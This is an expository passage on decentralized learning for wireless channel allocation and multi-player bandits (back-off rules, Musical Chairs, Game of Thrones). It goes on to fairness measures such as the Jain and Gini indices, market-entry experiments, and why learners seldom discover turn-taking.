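When there are many channels, agents can take longer to find a free one by listening than to resolve collisions. Cigler and Faltings simulated 64 agents that learned separately for each of 64 values of the common signal. The agents settled fastest with 32 channels and slowest with 64. With 64 channels, the last quiet agent has to find the only one still free. With 32, at least half the agents end up quiet, so many are listening when a channel becomes free.

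### Why holders are never displaced

An agent enters a channel only after hearing that it is free, and a channel with a holder is never free. Other agents therefore never collide with the holder, so the holder never backs off. This makes the rule fast, because each channel has to be settled only once, but it also makes exclusion permanent. In every later round of the running example, two agents listen to busy channels and so cannot transmit.

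The two quiet agents do react quickly if a holder leaves. With p = 1/2, one of them holds the vacant channel after two rounds on average. Under plain regret matching, the wait could be as long as the quiet period before the holder left.

All of this depends on clear feedback. If collisions and successes can be mistaken for each other, an agent can never be certain that it is alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that when every observation is possible whether or not an agent is alone, no rule with a fixed, finite memory can make the probability of failure go to zero. This result applies to the back-off rule, because an agent following it remembers only its current channel.

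### Speed against other learners and ALOHA

In Cigler and Faltings's experiments, the back-off rule settled faster than regret matching and the polynomial-weights learner, even though both had more information. An agent using the back-off rule commits to a channel after one success, whereas the regret-based learners shift towards a channel as evidence accumulates.

Compared with random access, the gain is in throughput. In slotted ALOHA, the version of ALOHA with synchronised rounds, N agents on one channel do best if each transmits with probability 1/N. A round then succeeds with probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which falls towards ALOHA's limit of 37% as N grows. A channel with a permanent holder carries a message every round, about 2.7 times as many. (Petri Mähönen and Marina Petrova, who adapted strategies from the minority game to radio channels in 2008, reached a stable throughput of about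 50%. Their agents chose from a fixed set of strategies that they could not adapt.)

In *Attachment learning for multi-channel allocation in distributed OFDMA networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2011) built the rule into a wireless network that splits a broadband channel into narrow subchannels. The devices could monitor all the subchannels at once, and they used the transmitted data as the common signal. According to Cigler and Faltings, the network's throughput was two to three times that of slotted ALOHA, roughly what the calculation predicts.

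### Musical Chairs

The back-off rule treats all channels as equally good, so an agent may keep a noisy channel while a better one is idle. When agents don't know the channels' quality in advance, they face a multi-player bandit problem. Each channel gives a random reward with an unknown average, and agents that collide get nothing. Researchers usually measure success by the regret of the whole group, not of each agent. This is the gap between the agents' total reward and that of the best fixed assignment of agents to channels.

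Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, proposed an algorithm called Musical Chairs for agents that agree on how good each channel is. They assume that there are fewer agents than channels and that an agent can tell when it has collided. The agents don't know how many others there are. Each one proceeds as follows:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, choose among all K channels at random. Record the average reward of each channel in the rounds without a collision, and count the collisions.
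2. Rank the channels and estimate the number of agents, N.
3. Choose at random among the N best channels, round after round, until one choice brings no collision.
4. Stay on that channel for good.

The estimate works because an agent that chooses at random avoids the N − 1 others with probability (1 − 1/K)^(N−1). If a fraction f of its rounds had no collision, solving for N gives

N ≈ 1 + log f / log(1 − 1/K),

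rounded to the nearest whole number. With six channels, an agent that collides in 42% of rounds concludes that there are four agents.

Ranking the channels takes most of the time. With four agents, six channels, a gap of 0.1 between the average rewards of the fourth- and fifth-best channels, and an error probability of 1%, the bounds by Rosenski and colleagues require about 9,500 rounds to estimate the number of agents and about 92,000 to rank the channels. Getting each agent onto its own channel adds at most 2e²N² to the expected regret, which is about 236 for N = 4. If the learning phase succeeds, regret stops growing once every agent has its own channel. An earlier algorithm by Orly Avner and Shie Mannor, which combined a standard bandit rule with ALOHA-style waiting times, had regret of order T^(2/3) after T rounds because its collisions became rarer but never stopped.

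To handle a changing population, Rosenski and colleagues restart the procedure at regular intervals, which requires a shared clock. If x agents join or leave during T rounds, regret is of order √(xT), up to logarithmic and other factors. Each restart also randomly reassigns the channels, although it is meant only to accommodate newcomers.

Musical Chairs performs badly when agents outnumber channels, because standing agents keep trying random channels and seated agents stay put after collisions. If the four agents in the running example used steps 3 and 4 on the two channels, two would eventually sit down and the other two would keep colliding with them forever. Each seated agent would have its channel to itself in only a quarter of rounds, so throughput would be 25%. At c = 1, each seated agent would lose 0.5 per round on average, and each standing agent would lose 1.

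Later work on bandits often assumes that there are enough channels for every device. In *Decentralized Learning for Channel Allocation in IoT Networks over Unlicensed Bandwidth*, Wang, Leshem and colleagues assume that devices can shift their transmissions in time so that they never outnumber the channels. If devices did outnumber channels, they would need a way to avoid collisions in addition to bandit learning. A disadvantaged agent in most multi-player bandit problems therefore gets a poor channel, whereas in the channel-selection game it gets none.

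Musical Chairs remains a common building block when there are enough channels. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) uses it to give each agent its own option when the agents have agreed on a set of good options but cannot see which are taken. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), some algorithms start by giving each agent its own channel, then have the agents move through the channels in step so they can explore without colliding.

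The last agent to settle on a channel causes the longest delay, just as under the back-off rule. With three agents and three perfect channels, the last agent misses the remaining free channel with probability 2/3 in each round. Zhang and colleagues propose a generalised version in which each agent keeps a list of channels where it recently failed, avoids them, and clears the list once it contains every channel. With three agents, the probability that some agent has not yet settled then falls by more than half per round in the long run, instead of by a third.

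### Game of Thrones

Musical Chairs seats agents at random among the best channels, which is good enough only if they agree on the channels' values. In the earlier example, two agents each value a different channel at 2 and the other at 1. Musical Chairs may seat each agent on the channel it values less, and both then stay there.

Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, designed an algorithm that finds the assignment with the highest total. An agent sees only its own rewards and doesn't know how many others there are, but there must be at least as many channels as agents. Rewards vary continuously, so a reward of exactly zero reveals a collision. (If a channel can pay zero without a collision, the agent needs a separate collision signal.) Play is divided into epochs with three phases:

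1. **Exploration.** Agents choose channels at random and estimate what each is worth to them.
2. **Game of Thrones.** Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent almost always repeats its usual channel and occasionally tries another. A discontent agent chooses at random.
3. **Exploitation.** Each agent stays on the channel it used most often while content in recent epochs.

In the second phase, a content agent stays content as long as it uses its usual channel without a collision. After a collision, an agent is always discontent. An agent that was discontent, or that tried a new channel, and had no collision becomes content there with probability

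(u/u_max) · ε^(u_max − u),

where u is its estimate of the channel's value, u_max is its estimate for its favourite, and ε is a small number. The further a channel falls short of the favourite, the less likely the agent is to accept it.

In the example with values of 2 and 1, let ε = 0.1 and suppose that both agents are discontent and choose different channels. If each is on its favourite, both become content with certainty. If each is on its less valuable channel, each becomes content with probability 0.05, so both do with probability 0.0025. Apart from the factors u/u_max, the probability that all agents become content is ε raised to the sum of their shortfalls. The dynamics therefore favour a high total payoff, even though no agent knows the others' payoffs.

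Bistritz and Leshem prove that if ε is small enough, the agents spend more than half of the second phase in the best assignment in the long run. Each agent's most frequent choice is then its part in that assignment, so it can identify that part without communicating. The exploitation phases double in length, so a million rounds contain only about 20 epochs, and the regret from the other two phases grows slowly. Total regret is of order (log T)^(1+δ) for any δ > 0, close to the lower bound of order log T.

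Choosing ε is difficult because how small it must be depends on the number of agents and their values, which the designer usually knows only roughly. A smaller ε also makes content agents slower to leave a bad assignment. The assignment with the highest total value may give one agent a channel that is nearly worthless to it, so max-min fair algorithms aim to help the worst-off agent instead.

| | Back-off rule | Musical Chairs | Game of Thrones |
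|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of agents** | At least the number of channels | Below the number of channels | At most the number of channels |
| **What an agent observes** | Success or collision; when quiet, whether one channel is free | Its reward and whether it collided | Its reward, with zero meaning a collision |
| **Where play settles** | A random pure equilibrium | A random seating on the best channels | The assignment with the highest total |

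### When a collision looks like a bad channel

In many settings, a reward of zero could mean either a collision or a poor channel, but a positive reward proves that the agent was alone. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) uses this fact to adapt Musical Chairs. An agent must also know how many zeros in a row to expect from a free channel, so the method requires a known lower bound on the average reward of the channels worth taking.

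Rewards that change arbitrarily are harder, because there may be no stable averages to learn. In 2020, Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li, Yuval Peres and Mark Sellke showed that two agents who cannot recognise collisions can keep regret over T rounds to order T^(3/4), and conjectured that nothing below T^(2/3) was possible without shared randomness. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) disproved the conjecture with a strategy whose regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, whenever there are fewer agents than channels. Over a million rounds, the three rates are about 32,000, 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring other factors. Gan also published a computer-checkable version of the proof.

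Gan's agents send messages by colliding on purpose. A receiver waits on a channel, and the sender either joins it or stays away, depending on whether a random selection of the message's bits has an odd or even sum. A positive reward means the sender stayed away, which gives the receiver one equation about the message. The receiver learns nothing from a zero. After enough positive rewards, it can solve for the whole message.

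An adversary could block the messages by setting rewards to zero, but even the best assignment would then earn nothing on those channels, so the delay adds little regret. One agent explores in every round while the others rarely move, which keeps the number of messages small. The strategy does not solve the problem of identical agents, because Gan's agents have distinct labels from the start and one of them is the coordinator. It also assumes that the agents know how many of them there are and that the adversary fixes all rewards in advance.

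Agents that can see their collisions need to communicate very little. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) achieves near-optimal regret both for the group and for each agent, while the amount of communication grows only like log log T, where T is the number of rounds.

Agents that come and go without a shared clock cannot restart together as Rosenski's do. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) handles this case when there are at most half as many agents as channels. An agent detects that a channel has become free because its chance of avoiding a collision there rises from almost zero to about 18%. Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet (2026) prove in *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* that if agents also value the channels differently and are active for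 different shares of the time, finding the best allocation is NP-hard even for a central planner. They give centralised methods that come within a guaranteed factor of the best allocation, but how agents could learn such an allocation without a central controller remains open.

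## How unequal the outcome is and which agents are left out

Most of the learning rules described so far lead to a pure equilibrium. In the running example, this means that two of the four agents hold a channel in every round and the other two never get one. With 64 agents and one channel, 63 agents get nothing. We need a measure of inequality to compare such cases with each other and with arrangements in which agents share the channels over time.

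### Three measures of inequality

Engineers often use the Jain index, which comes from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. If agent i receives an amount xᵢ, the index is

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N · Σ xᵢ²).

It equals 1 when all N agents receive the same amount. In a settled pure equilibrium, C agents succeed in every round and the other N − C never do, so both sums equal C and

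J = C²/(N·C) = C/N.

Jain's index is 0.5 in the running example and 1/64, or about 0.016, for 64 agents on one channel. If k of n agents split something equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n, the fraction of agents who benefit. Jain and colleagues used squares for this reason, since a higher power r in place of 2 would give (k/n)^(r−1), which is harder to interpret.

They also explain the flaws in some older measures. The variance depends on the units, so incomes of 1, 3 and 5 dollars have a variance of 4, but the same incomes in cents have a variance of 40,000. The ratio of the smallest share to the largest ignores everyone in between, so it is 1/5 for both incomes of 1, 3 and 5 and incomes of 1, 4 and 5.

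The Jain index requires non-negative amounts. Payoffs in the channel-selection game can be negative, so the index has to be calculated from counts of successful transmissions instead.

By this measure, a pure equilibrium is the most unequal way to use all the channels. Let xᵢ be the share of rounds in which agent i succeeds. When all C channels are used, these shares sum to C, and since none exceeds 1, their squares sum to at most C. The index is therefore at least C/N, and it equals C/N only if every agent either always succeeds or never does.

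The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N² · average share).

It is 0 when all shares are equal. In a settled pure equilibrium it is 1 − C/N, which equals 1 minus the Jain index. A third measure is the share of the worst-off agent, which is 0 in any pure equilibrium with more agents than channels.

| Share of rounds in which each of the four agents succeeds | Jain index | Gini coefficient | Worst-off agent's share |
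|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (pure equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 each (a rota) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.206 each (symmetric mixed equilibrium) | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |

The second and third rows have the same Jain index and the same Gini coefficient, although one agent has no access in the second row and every agent has some in the third. Both measures can also make exclusion look trivial. With 64 agents and 63 channels, the Jain index is 0.98, but one agent never transmits. The worst-off agent's share shows that someone is excluded but not how many, since it is 0 whether one agent lacks access or 63 do. Jain and colleagues mention an even blunter criterion by Bharath-Kumar and Jaffe, under which a scheme is unfair if any user gets zero throughput and fair otherwise.

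Neither the Jain index nor the Gini coefficient reflects waste. The symmetric mixed equilibrium has a perfect score on both, although more than half of the channel capacity goes unused. These measures also depend on the period they cover. In any round of a rota, the Jain index is 0.5 because only two agents can transmit, but over a full cycle it is 1.

### Equal chances or equal shares

Identical agents that follow the same rule all have the same chance of getting a channel. For the back-off rule, Cigler and Faltings give this chance as C/N, which is 1/2 in the running example. In the fair-division literature, this is called ex-ante fairness because it concerns what agents can expect before the outcome is known, while ex-post fairness concerns the allocation they end up with.

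*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) measures the difference with two numbers: the highest expected cost of any agent, and the expected cost of whichever agent turns out to be worst off. Let an agent's cost be the share of rounds in which it has no channel. If a rule randomly picks two of four agents to hold the channels permanently, every agent's expected cost is 1/2, but the worst-off agent always has a cost of 1. Under a rota, both numbers are 1/2.

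Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, consider two agents and a single item that can't be divided. One agent has to go without, so the best anyone can offer is an equal chance, such as a coin toss. With two items, a coin toss for both together still gives each agent an equal chance, but it leaves one with nothing when each could have had an item. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that a procedure should be fair both in the chances it gives agents beforehand and in the outcome it produces.

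A single round of the running example is like the case with one item, because two channels cannot serve four agents. A hundred rounds are more like the case with two items, because they contain 200 slots, enough for every agent to have 50. However, a pure equilibrium gives 100 slots to each of two agents and none to the other two.

A single lottery for all rounds and a new lottery in each round are equally fair ex ante. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) studies goods that arrive one at a time and shows that giving each good to a random agent equalises what agents can expect. The proof does not require the draws for different goods to be independent, so the result also holds when a single draw allocates all of them. But if a new draw picked two of the four agents in every round, each agent would have a channel in 40 to 60 of 100 rounds with a probability of about 96%, whereas with a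 single draw it would have a channel in all 100 rounds or in none.

There are two main arguments that equal chances are enough. One is that all agents follow the same rule with the same information, so none can complain that the procedure favours another. *On picking sequences for chores* (2022) calls this kind of standard procedural fairness and notes that people do not agree on a single definition of fairness. The other is that agents may not care whether they get an equal chance or an equal share. If each slot is worth the same and agents are risk neutral, a 50% chance of 100 slots is worth as much as 50 slots for certain.

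But the first slot is often worth more than the hundredth. A sensor that has to report once an hour gains a lot from occasional access and little more from constant access. Suppose that access in a share s of rounds is worth √s. Guaranteed access in half the rounds is then worth about 0.71, while an even chance of access in every round or none is worth 0.5. Before knowing the lottery's result, even a purely self-interested agent with these values would prefer taking turns.

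The chances are also equal only at the start. Once play has settled, two agents have no chance of a channel in any later round, and an agent that arrives after the draw never had a chance. Equal chances are therefore a weak standard for a game that lasts many rounds if the agents can get equal shares without any loss. How they coordinate determines whether they can.

### The cost of equality without memory

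If N agents share one channel and each transmits with the same probability q in every round, independently of the others and of past rounds, they all succeed equally often. This scheme is slotted ALOHA. The probability that a round succeeds is N·q·(1 − q)^(N−1), which is highest at q = 1/N. The maximum throughput is therefore (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is 50% for two agents, 44% for three, 42% for four and 39% for ten, and falls towards 1/e as N grows. *Unsourced Random Access* (2025) gives the same limit for a large population in which an average of λ devices transmit per slot. A slot then succeeds with probability λe^(−λ), which is highest at λ = 1, where about 37% of slots succeed, another 37% are empty, and 26% have a collision. *The Story of 1/e* (2022) proves that the limit also holds when messages expire after a fixed deadline of any length.

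In the running example, throughput is highest when each agent uses each channel with probability 1/4. Each channel then carries a message in (3/4)³, or about 42%, of rounds, so the four agents successfully send 0.84 messages per round instead of 2. With c = 1, so many transmissions collide that each agent loses about 0.08 per round and would do better to stay silent. Even at the much lower transmission rate that maximizes their payoffs, each earns only about 0.09 per round, compared with 0.5 under a rota.

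Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced a general measure of such losses, the price of fairness, in 2011. It is the share of the highest possible total that agents give up in order to have a fair allocation:

(highest total − total of the fair allocation) / highest total.

When the four agents randomise independently, sharing equally reduces throughput by 58% and, at c = 1, payoff by 82%. A rota also gives them equal shares, but with no loss of throughput or payoff.

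Bertsimas and colleagues also proved upper bounds on this loss. If n agents could each obtain the same maximum payoff, and the set of achievable payoffs is convex, making the worst-off agent as well off as possible reduces the total payoff by at most a fraction 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². For four agents this is 36%, well below the 58% loss from independent play. The bound does not apply to independent play because its achievable payoffs do not form a convex set. Two radios on one channel can achieve (1, 0) or (0, 1), but not the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), unless they alternate or use a common lottery.

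Even a little memory can remove most of the loss. *Medium Access Control Protocols With Memory* (2009) analyses rules that are the same for all agents and make each agent's probability of transmitting depend on what it did and observed in the previous round. Under one such rule for four agents on one channel, an agent that has just succeeded transmits again with probability 0.99 while the others wait. After a collision or an empty round, all four transmit with probability 1/4. An agent keeps the channel for 100 rounds on average, and each changeover wastes about 2.4 rounds, so throughput is nearly 98%. All four agents get equal shares in the long run, but an agent that has just given up the channel waits about 300 rounds on average for its next turn.

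The conflict between equality and efficiency therefore arises because identical agents act independently and without memory, not because channels are scarce. If the agents take turns, they share the same two channels equally and waste nothing once they have settled on an order.

### Who wins when agents differ

Equal chances require identical agents, and under the back-off rule even a small difference in behaviour can decide who gets the channel. Suppose that two radios collide, and that radio 1 goes quiet after each collision with probability p₁ and radio 2 with probability p₂. If both persist or both go quiet, they collide again later, so only the rounds in which exactly one gives way matter. Radio 1 ends up with the channel with probability

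(1 − p₁)·p₂ / [(1 − p₁)·p₂ + p₁·(1 − p₂)].

If radio 1 backs off with probability p₁ = 0.5 and radio 2 with probability p₂ = 0.1, radio 1 wins only 10% of the time. The radio that is less likely to back off has the advantage, and one that never backs off always wins against one that does.

A faster learner can win or lose the channel, depending on where the radios start. Suppose two radios use multiplicative weights with small steps at c = 1, and both start with the same probability of transmitting, but radio 1 has the larger step size. If that probability is below 1/2, each radio finds the channel free more than half the time, so both start to transmit more. Radio 1 passes 1/2 first, which makes transmitting worth less than silence for radio 2, and radio 1 gets the channel. If both start above 1/2, transmitting is worth less than silence for both, so they cut back. Radio 1 drops below 1/2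 first, and radio 2 gets the channel.

Four agents that start out equally likely to stay silent or use either of the two channels are in a similar position to the radios that start above 1/2. At first, a transmission is worth 2 × (2/3)³ − 1, or about −0.41, so all four begin by transmitting less often, and the fast learners cut back the most.

Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, found that faster learners do better in simulated transport networks. They simulated 200 commuters travelling to the same destination, half from each of two starting points. Each commuter chose routes using ε-greedy Q-learning, exploring less as the 10,000 rounds went on. They ran each experiment 40 times. In some experiments, all commuters learned at the same rate, which the researchers varied between experiments. In the others, the average rate was 0.2,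 but commuters from one starting point learned up to five times as fast as those from the other. At the largest gap, the rates were about 0.33 and 0.07.

One of the networks Michailidis and colleagues study is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. They report that adding a link with no delay raises the total delay at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the optimum stays at 300 and the two groups still have equal delays. (The delay formulas printed in the paper don't match these totals, because they give a minimum of 350 without the link.) When all the simulated commuters learned at the same rate, the total delay settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and the difference between the groups fluctuated around zero. When the rates differed, the group that learned faster had shorter journeys and kept this advantage to the end.

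Michailidis and colleagues measure efficiency during learning with the Price of Learning, which is the expected total cost of the commuters' current strategies divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the Braess network, this ratio was about the same whether the groups learned at equal or unequal rates, so someone who looked only at total cost would have missed the inequality.

Their other network is a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling from the west and the east to Central Station. Without learning, each expansion makes the equilibrium both more efficient and more equal:

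| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | Extra average cost for western commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With a hypothetical West–Amstel link | 6,648 | 4.52 |

In all three networks the equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost, but learners did not always reach it. Both before and after the North–South line was added, the Price of Learning eventually fell to 1 at every ratio of learning rates, though at 5 to 1 it stayed well above 1 for thousands of rounds. With the line in place, western commuters ended up with longer journeys than at equilibrium if eastern commuters learned faster. With the West–Amstel link, the Price of Learning stayed above 1 permanently at some ratios, and in several cases the slower learners had persistently longer journeys.

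The simulations use routing games without exclusive access, so a slow learner has a longer journey but still arrives. They also have no equivalent of the case where two radios both begin by backing off and the faster learner loses the channel altogether. The simulations show that differences in learning can create lasting inequality among otherwise similar agents, but not that fast learners would win in the channel-selection game.

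Michailidis and colleagues interpret learning rates as a proxy for wealth, and cite evidence that richer people explore more and tolerate more risk. But all their simulated commuters explore equally and differ only in how strongly they react to new experience, so the simulations do not directly test the effects of differences in exploration or risk tolerance.

### Sorting in market-entry experiments

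People also divide into permanent users and permanent outsiders. Duffy and Hopkins (2005), in *Learning, information, and sorting in market entry games*, studied a game in which each player enters a market or stays out, and the payoff from entering falls as more players enter. The game resembles the channel-selection game with one resource, except that the resource has room for more than one user and crowding reduces payoffs gradually.

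Duffy and Hopkins first proved that two standard models of learning lead to what they call sorting, where some players always enter and the others never do. In the first model, players reinforce only the action they took. In the second, a version of fictitious play, they also consider the payoff the alternative would have given them. If the market's capacity is not a whole number, players in the first model converge to a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Players in the second converge to a point near a pure equilibrium if they respond strongly enough to differences in payoff.

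The proof uses the replicator equation and generalises the saddle calculation for the two radios. Near an equilibrium in which all players randomise, a player's drift towards entering depends on how often the others enter but not on how often it does. The matrix describing small deviations therefore has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They are real and not all zero, so at least one is positive, and play moves away from the equilibrium along the corresponding eigenvector.

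To test the prediction, Duffy and Hopkins ran nine sessions with six students each, 54 in total. Each group played the same game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8, and entering paid $8 + 2(2.1 − m), where m was the number of entrants, so two entrants earned $8.20 each and three earned $6.20. In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and four always stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22.

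The sessions differed in what the players knew. Duffy and Hopkins measured sorting by the Gini coefficient of how often each player entered. It would be 0 if all six players entered equally often and 0.667 if the same two always entered and the other four never did.

| What players knew | Average Gini coefficient, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|
| Only their own payoffs | 0.616 |
| The payoff rule and how many players entered | 0.496 |
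| The payoff rule and which players entered | 0.650 |

Sorting was strongest when players could see who had entered. Two of the three groups in this condition reached a pure equilibrium and stayed there, one from round 54 and the other from round 85. The third was in a pure equilibrium only from round 63 to round 69, although four of its six members had each settled on one action by the end. Neither learning model explains why it helped to know who had entered, since both predict that only the number of entrants matters.

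A high Gini coefficient for entry does not prove that a group has reached equilibrium. In one group whose players saw only their own payoffs, the coefficient was 0.59 in the last ten rounds, but an average of only 1.1 players entered per round, which left much of the market's capacity unused.

Persistence seems to have decided who got in, at least in the group that settled in round 54. Three of its players competed for the two places, and their average earnings dropped to $6.20 in rounds 31 to 40. One of them eventually gave up. Of the two who kept their places, one entered in 98% of all rounds and the other in 81%. Duffy and Hopkins looked for other players who accepted losses to establish themselves as entrants, but found no clear case.

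The inequality in access hardly affected earnings. At a pure equilibrium, the Jain index is 1/3 for market entry but 0.9999 for pay, because entrants earned only 20 cents more per round than outsiders. Players were paid for just four randomly chosen rounds, so entering every round was worth only about 80 cents more in total than staying out. In the channel-selection game, the agents that hold channels get the entire payoff. The experiment shows that people sort themselves into entrants and outsiders even when the reward for entering is small, but it does not show that they would accept exclusion when much more is at stake.

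None of the groups took turns, although everyone could have gained from it. If the six players had taken turns as the sole entrant, each would have earned $10.20 in one round out of six and $8 in the others, an average of about $8.37, which is more than the $8.20 that even the permanent entrants earned.

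## Why learners seldom discover turn-taking

Agents in the channel-selection game have even less reason to take turns than the players in the market-entry experiment, because turn-taking does not raise the total payoff. The pure equilibria already use every channel, so the left-out agents can gain access only if the agents that hold the channels lose some of theirs.

### An equilibrium that needs memory

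Suppose agents 1 and 2 use the two channels of the running example in odd rounds, and agents 3 and 4 use them in even rounds. The agents' choices in each round then form one of the 12 pure equilibria, so no agent gains in that round by departing from the schedule. A departure doesn't affect later rounds either, because the other agents' choices depend only on the round number. The schedule is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, even if the agents care nothing about the future.

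The same argument applies to any fixed sequence of the 12 pure equilibria, including one repeated forever. Turn-taking is therefore consistent with equilibrium theory, but no more so than permanent exclusion.

Most of the learners described so far can't represent a turn-taking schedule. They keep one set of probabilities for all rounds, so they can't do one thing in odd rounds and another in even rounds. Their probabilities change with experience, but success makes an agent more likely to transmit again, whereas turn-taking requires it to stop transmitting after a success.

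A small amount of memory is enough to represent turn-taking. Two radios alternate if each transmits only when the other was the last to use the channel. With more agents on one channel, each can wait until a particular other agent has had its turn. The agents still have to discover these rules, however, and the current holder loses from the change. Suppose that radio 1 transmits in every round and radio 2 never does. Radio 1 could limit itself to odd rounds, and radio 2 could start to transmit in even rounds. With c = 1, their average payoffs per round are:

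| | Radio 2 never transmits | Radio 2 transmits in even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio 1 transmits in every round** | 1, 0 | 0, −1/2 |
| **Radio 1 transmits in odd rounds** | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If only one radio changes its behaviour, it loses 1/2 per round. If both change together, they reach turn-taking, but radio 1 earns only half of what it earned before. By contrast, moving from the symmetric mixed equilibrium to a pure one leaves no radio worse off.

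Agents might also start taking turns by luck before anyone has secured the channel, but this becomes less likely as the number of agents grows. Suppose that N agents share one channel, remember who used it last, and learn a separate rule for what to do after each agent's turn. If they care only about the current round, luck may decide who transmits next in each of these N situations, so that each agent's successor is equally likely to be any of the N agents, including itself. All N agents get regular turns only if the successors form a single cycle, which has probability (N − 1)!/N^N. This is 1/4 for two agents, 2.3% for four and less than 0.004% for ten. With four agents, there is a 55% chance that one of them ends up using the channel in every round.

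### The Battle of the Exes

People sometimes do better. *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) studies a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners each choose between two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they choose different shops, the one at the better shop gets the higher payoff, and if they meet, both get nothing. As with two radios, a single round has two pure equilibria with unequal payoffs and a wasteful mixed one. When the game is repeated, the players can take turns at the better shop. The main difference from the radios is that the player at the worse shop still gets something.

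Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 284 pairs online, and their main comparisons cover 223 of them. Each player steered a figure on a screen towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent. The other paid 2 cents for some pairs, who played 60 rounds, and 4 cents for the rest, who played 50. In one condition, players chose a target without seeing each other's choice and could not change course. In the other, they saw each other move and could turn at any time.

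Players who could see each other move earned 84% of the available money, compared with about 70% for those who could not. Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness by dividing how often the less successful player got the higher payoff by how often the other player did. At the higher stakes, this ratio was 0.69 with visible movement and 0.51 without. At the lower stakes, the ratios were 0.69 and 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

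Visible movement helps because players can notice a conflict in time for one of them to give way. When the stakes were higher, players at first held their course longer before one gave way, but within the first third of the game they had less conflict than players with lower stakes. Their behaviour also became more predictable from round to round. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that costly early conflicts led these pairs to establish a lasting convention, while pairs with less at stake could settle each round as it came.

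A pair can score high on fairness without taking turns. The better target changed places at random, so two players who always went to opposite ends of the screen got equal shares in the long run. Pairs who couldn't see each other when choosing used this convention more often than pairs who could.

Computer learners have had mixed results in the same game, according to studies of independent Q-learners reviewed in *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026). Puig Camps (2018) found that learners settled on stable, fixed strategies under some learning settings. Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla (2018) made learners weigh losses more heavily than gains, which led them to alternate when they could see each other move.

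### The Honey-Jar Game

Papadopoulos and colleagues designed a related game for more than two agents, the Honey-Jar Game. In each episode, n agents start two steps away from a jar of honey. At each step, they see each other's positions and simultaneously choose to move forward or stay. The episode ends when an agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each of them gets 100/n, and if all n arrive together, nobody gets anything.

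The agents were independent Q-learners in groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 or 10. Their learning rate was 0.3, and their discount factor of 0.999 gave future rewards almost full weight. At first they chose a random action 90% of the time, falling steadily to 0.4% over the first three-quarters of training. Training lasted from 1,000 episodes for two agents to 385,281 for ten. In one version, an agent's decisions could depend only on the current positions, while in the other they could also depend on who, if anyone, had won alone in the previous episode.

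(*The Coordination Gap* states that agents in both versions can represent a rotation. But every episode starts from the same positions, so agents with fixed policies that see only positions repeat the same behaviour each time. Agents that also know the last winner can rotate if each one waits for a particular other agent to win.)

The benchmark is Perfect Alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes. To measure how close play comes to it, Papadopoulos and colleagues examine every run of n consecutive episodes, called a window. Let f be the number of different agents that reach the jar in a window, τ the total number of arrivals, and Y_ℓ the number of agents that arrive in the window's ℓ-th episode. The window's score on their main measure, CALT, is

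(f/τ)² · Σ(n − Y_ℓ) / [n(n − 1)],

and the overall score is the average over all windows. The second factor lowers the score when agents arrive together. If every episode has a single winner, this factor is 1, and the window's score is the square of the share of agents that won in it.

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, applies the measure to two short sequences of winners. In ABABABAB and ABBAABBA, agents A and B each win four times, so both sequences have a perfect Jain index. Every two-episode window of the first sequence contains both agents, so its score is 1. The windows of the second are AB, BB, BA, AA, AB, BB and BA. The four with both agents score 1 and the three with only one agent score 0.25, so the average is 4.75/7, or about 0.68. If A won every time, the score would be 0.25.

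These results from the companion paper compare learners that saw only positions with agents that moved or stayed at random. Efficiency is the total reward as a share of what the agents would have earned if every episode had a single winner.

| Agents | Reward fairness, learners | Efficiency, learners | Efficiency, random play | Alternation, learners | Alternation, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
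| 2 | 0.490 | 0.666 | 0.818 | 0.315 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.517 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.457 | 0.727 | 0.059 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.402 | 0.526 | 0.025 | 0.147 |
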